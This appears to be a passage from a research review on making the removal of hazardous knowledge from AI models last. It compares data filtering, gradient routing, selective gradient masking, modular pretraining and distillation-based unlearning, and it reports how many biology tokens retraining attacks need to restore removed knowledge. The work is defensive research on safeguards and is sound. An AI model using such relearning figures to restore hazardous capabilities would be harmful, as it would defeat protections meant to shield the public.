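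O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise technical knowledge comes from a small share of documents, while a tendency to comply or be abusive doesn't require that knowledge. A model can learn that tendency from almost any text in which people answer questions or insult one another. This is plausible, but the test used only one pair of small models.

Filtering a subject out of a model's pretraining data doesn't seem to prevent the model from learning to refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford's token-filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did. A developer could therefore combine filtering with refusal training, and if later customization weakened the refusals, the model would have less to reveal.

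### A filtered image model

Developers of image models tried filtering earlier. In November 2022, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0, which it had trained from scratch on pictures screened for explicit content. The strict filter had also removed many ordinary pictures of people, and users complained about how the model drew people. Two weeks later, the company relaxed the safeguard itself by training 2.0 further with a looser filter and releasing the result as version 2.1.

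It's harder to say what users' later customization restored. In their tests on version 2.1, Suriyakumar and colleagues looked at unsafe content that they had erased after pretraining, not the explicit material that the filter was designed to remove, so their results don't answer this question. A direct test would be to customize version 2.0 on harmless pictures and measure nudity in its output before and after.

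Filtering may protect image models less well than language models against deliberate retraining, since a few photographs can teach an image model a new subject, whereas the biology filtered out in *Deep Ignorance* was spread across thousands of papers.

### Confining knowledge to weights that a developer can delete

Filters miss some harmful documents, and the model learns as much from these as from any others. Developers can instead train on all the data but direct the unwanted knowledge into a few reserved weights, which they delete before release.

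*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the general method, which blocks parts of the gradient depending on the training example to control where in the network the model stores what it learns. In a model with 0.7 billion parameters, the researchers directed what the model learned from 20 virology words to a reserved part of the early layers, then deleted that part. After a little repair training and retraining on two hazardous-biology documents, the loss was 0.182 higher than before the deletion on hazardous biology and only 0.032 higher on general text. Retraining on two documents is a very weak attack, though. In a smaller model trained on children's stories, when every unwanted story was labeled, the method resisted retraining only about as well as ordinary unlearning after the researchers corrected for general damage to the model. It did better than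 data filtering when labels were missing.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking. They trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology. In each layer they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units. Training then depends on the text:

- For articles labelled as biology, the whole network makes the prediction, but only the reserved weights change.
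- For a sample of other articles, the reserved weights are off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.
- For everything else, training proceeds as usual.

Knowledge from unlabelled biology text also tends to end up in the reserved weights, because those weights already help to predict such text and so receive much of the gradient. In an earlier experiment with English and Spanish stories, the rest of the network learned only as much from 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens as it would have from 965,000 in ordinary training.

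Shilov and colleagues measured how well the removal lasted by retraining each model on a mixture of biology and other articles until it predicted biology as well as a model whose biology knowledge had never been removed. They compared their method with two filters and with RMU, which makes a model unlearn a topic after training by pushing its activations for that topic in a random direction.

| Method | Biology tokens needed to relearn |
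|---|---|
| RMU, after pretraining | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and earth science | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

Biology made up 3.7 percent of the 3.7 billion training tokens, or about 137 million. The masked model therefore needed about two thirds as much biology to relearn the subject as the original training data contained, while the RMU model needed less than a tenth. The filtered models never trained on the articles labelled as biology, so they provide a control that most unlearning studies lack. Compared with that control, gradient masking came close to removing the knowledge, but RMU did not.

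The method slowed general learning by about 5 or 6 percent, which left the model slightly weaker, and this may account for a little of its resistance. Shilov and colleagues measured only how well the models predicted text. They expect that, as with filtering, a model trained this way could still use harmful information supplied in a prompt.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, tested a related design in models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They add a small module for each sensitive subject to every layer:

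$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_i m_i\, E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

$E_1$ is the main part of the layer and is always on. Every other $E_i$ is a module for one subject, and $m_i$ is 1 when that module is on and 0 when it is off. Text on virology always trains the virology module but only sometimes trains the shared weights. In the 800-million-parameter model, the modules covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp.

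With a module switched off, the model resisted relearning the subject about as well as a model trained on filtered data, and better than one that had unlearned the subject after training. The gap between filtered and ordinary models on the missing subjects grew with model size, and the modular models showed nearly the same gap. But the relearning test used only about half a million tokens, and Roland and colleagues expect even filtered models to partly recover the knowledge with substantially more.

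The main aim is to let a company offer different abilities to different customers from one trained model. For an open-weight release, the developer would have to delete the sensitive modules, because a user could otherwise switch them back on.

### Copying an unlearned model into a fresh one

A developer who has already trained a model can make it unlearn a subject and then use distillation, which trains a new network, the student, to reproduce the model's output probabilities. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) first used distillation for an experiment that bears directly on the shared-mechanism explanation.

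Researchers trained a 100-million-parameter model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a second model of the same design on English alone. They then trained two students to copy the English-only model's outputs on both languages. One student started from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights. Both matched the English-only model almost perfectly, so their outputs showed no knowledge of Korean.

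Lee and colleagues trained all the models on Korean for up to 500 steps. The student that had started from the bilingual model relearned Korean much faster than the student that had started from random weights, which was about as slow as the English-only model. The results were the same at every learning rate they tried, and when the forbidden skills were multiplication and division.

The practical version replaces the English-only model, which a developer wouldn't have, with one that has unlearned the subject in the usual way. Distilling it into a random network made relearning much slower for all three unlearning methods tested. This costs almost as much as pretraining again, so Lee and colleagues also propose a cheaper method, UNDO, which only partly damages the unlearned model before repairing it by distillation:

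$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

$N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its size, and $\alpha$ sets how much of the old weights to discard. A larger $\alpha$ slows relearning but lengthens the repair. In the small models, the strongest setting matched filtering's resistance with 60 to 80 percent of the computation, and developers needed to label only 0.01 percent of the pretraining data.

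UNDO worked less well on Gemma-2-2B, a released model with about 2 billion parameters. It slowed the relearning of WMDP's biology and cybersecurity material but lowered the MMLU score by an average of 4.88 points, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues think the repair was too short, since it used only 0.015 percent as much data as the original pretraining.

### What makes a removal last

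The two students are strong evidence that the optimizer is not the cause. They differed only in their starting weights, but only one kept a hidden ability to recover Korean. Gradient descent changes the weights only until the outputs match. A model that already knows Korean can match them by learning to suppress that knowledge, which a randomly initialized network doesn't have.

The size and timing of the change seem to matter more, but neither alone determines whether removal lasts. UNDO is applied after pretraining, but it can still make removal last if it destroys enough of the old weights. Gradient masking also deletes weights late, and the deletion is small, but it lasts because earlier training has gathered the knowledge in those weights. Cloud and colleagues cite evidence that models relearn quickly when researchers instead search an ordinary network for the relevant weights and prune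 them, perhaps because such searches miss part of what the model knows.

A small amount of safety tuning late in training therefore probably fails because it leaves most of the stored knowledge in place. The evidence for this is stronger for facts than for refusals, and most of the direct comparisons used models with fewer than a billion parameters.

Starting earlier isn't always better for refusals and other dispositions. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) began safety interventions at different points in pretraining and then fine-tuned the models on harmless mathematics. The models were safest under ordinary sampling when the interventions began about 20 percent of the way through pretraining. Before any fine-tuning, the models trained only on safe data were the least safe.
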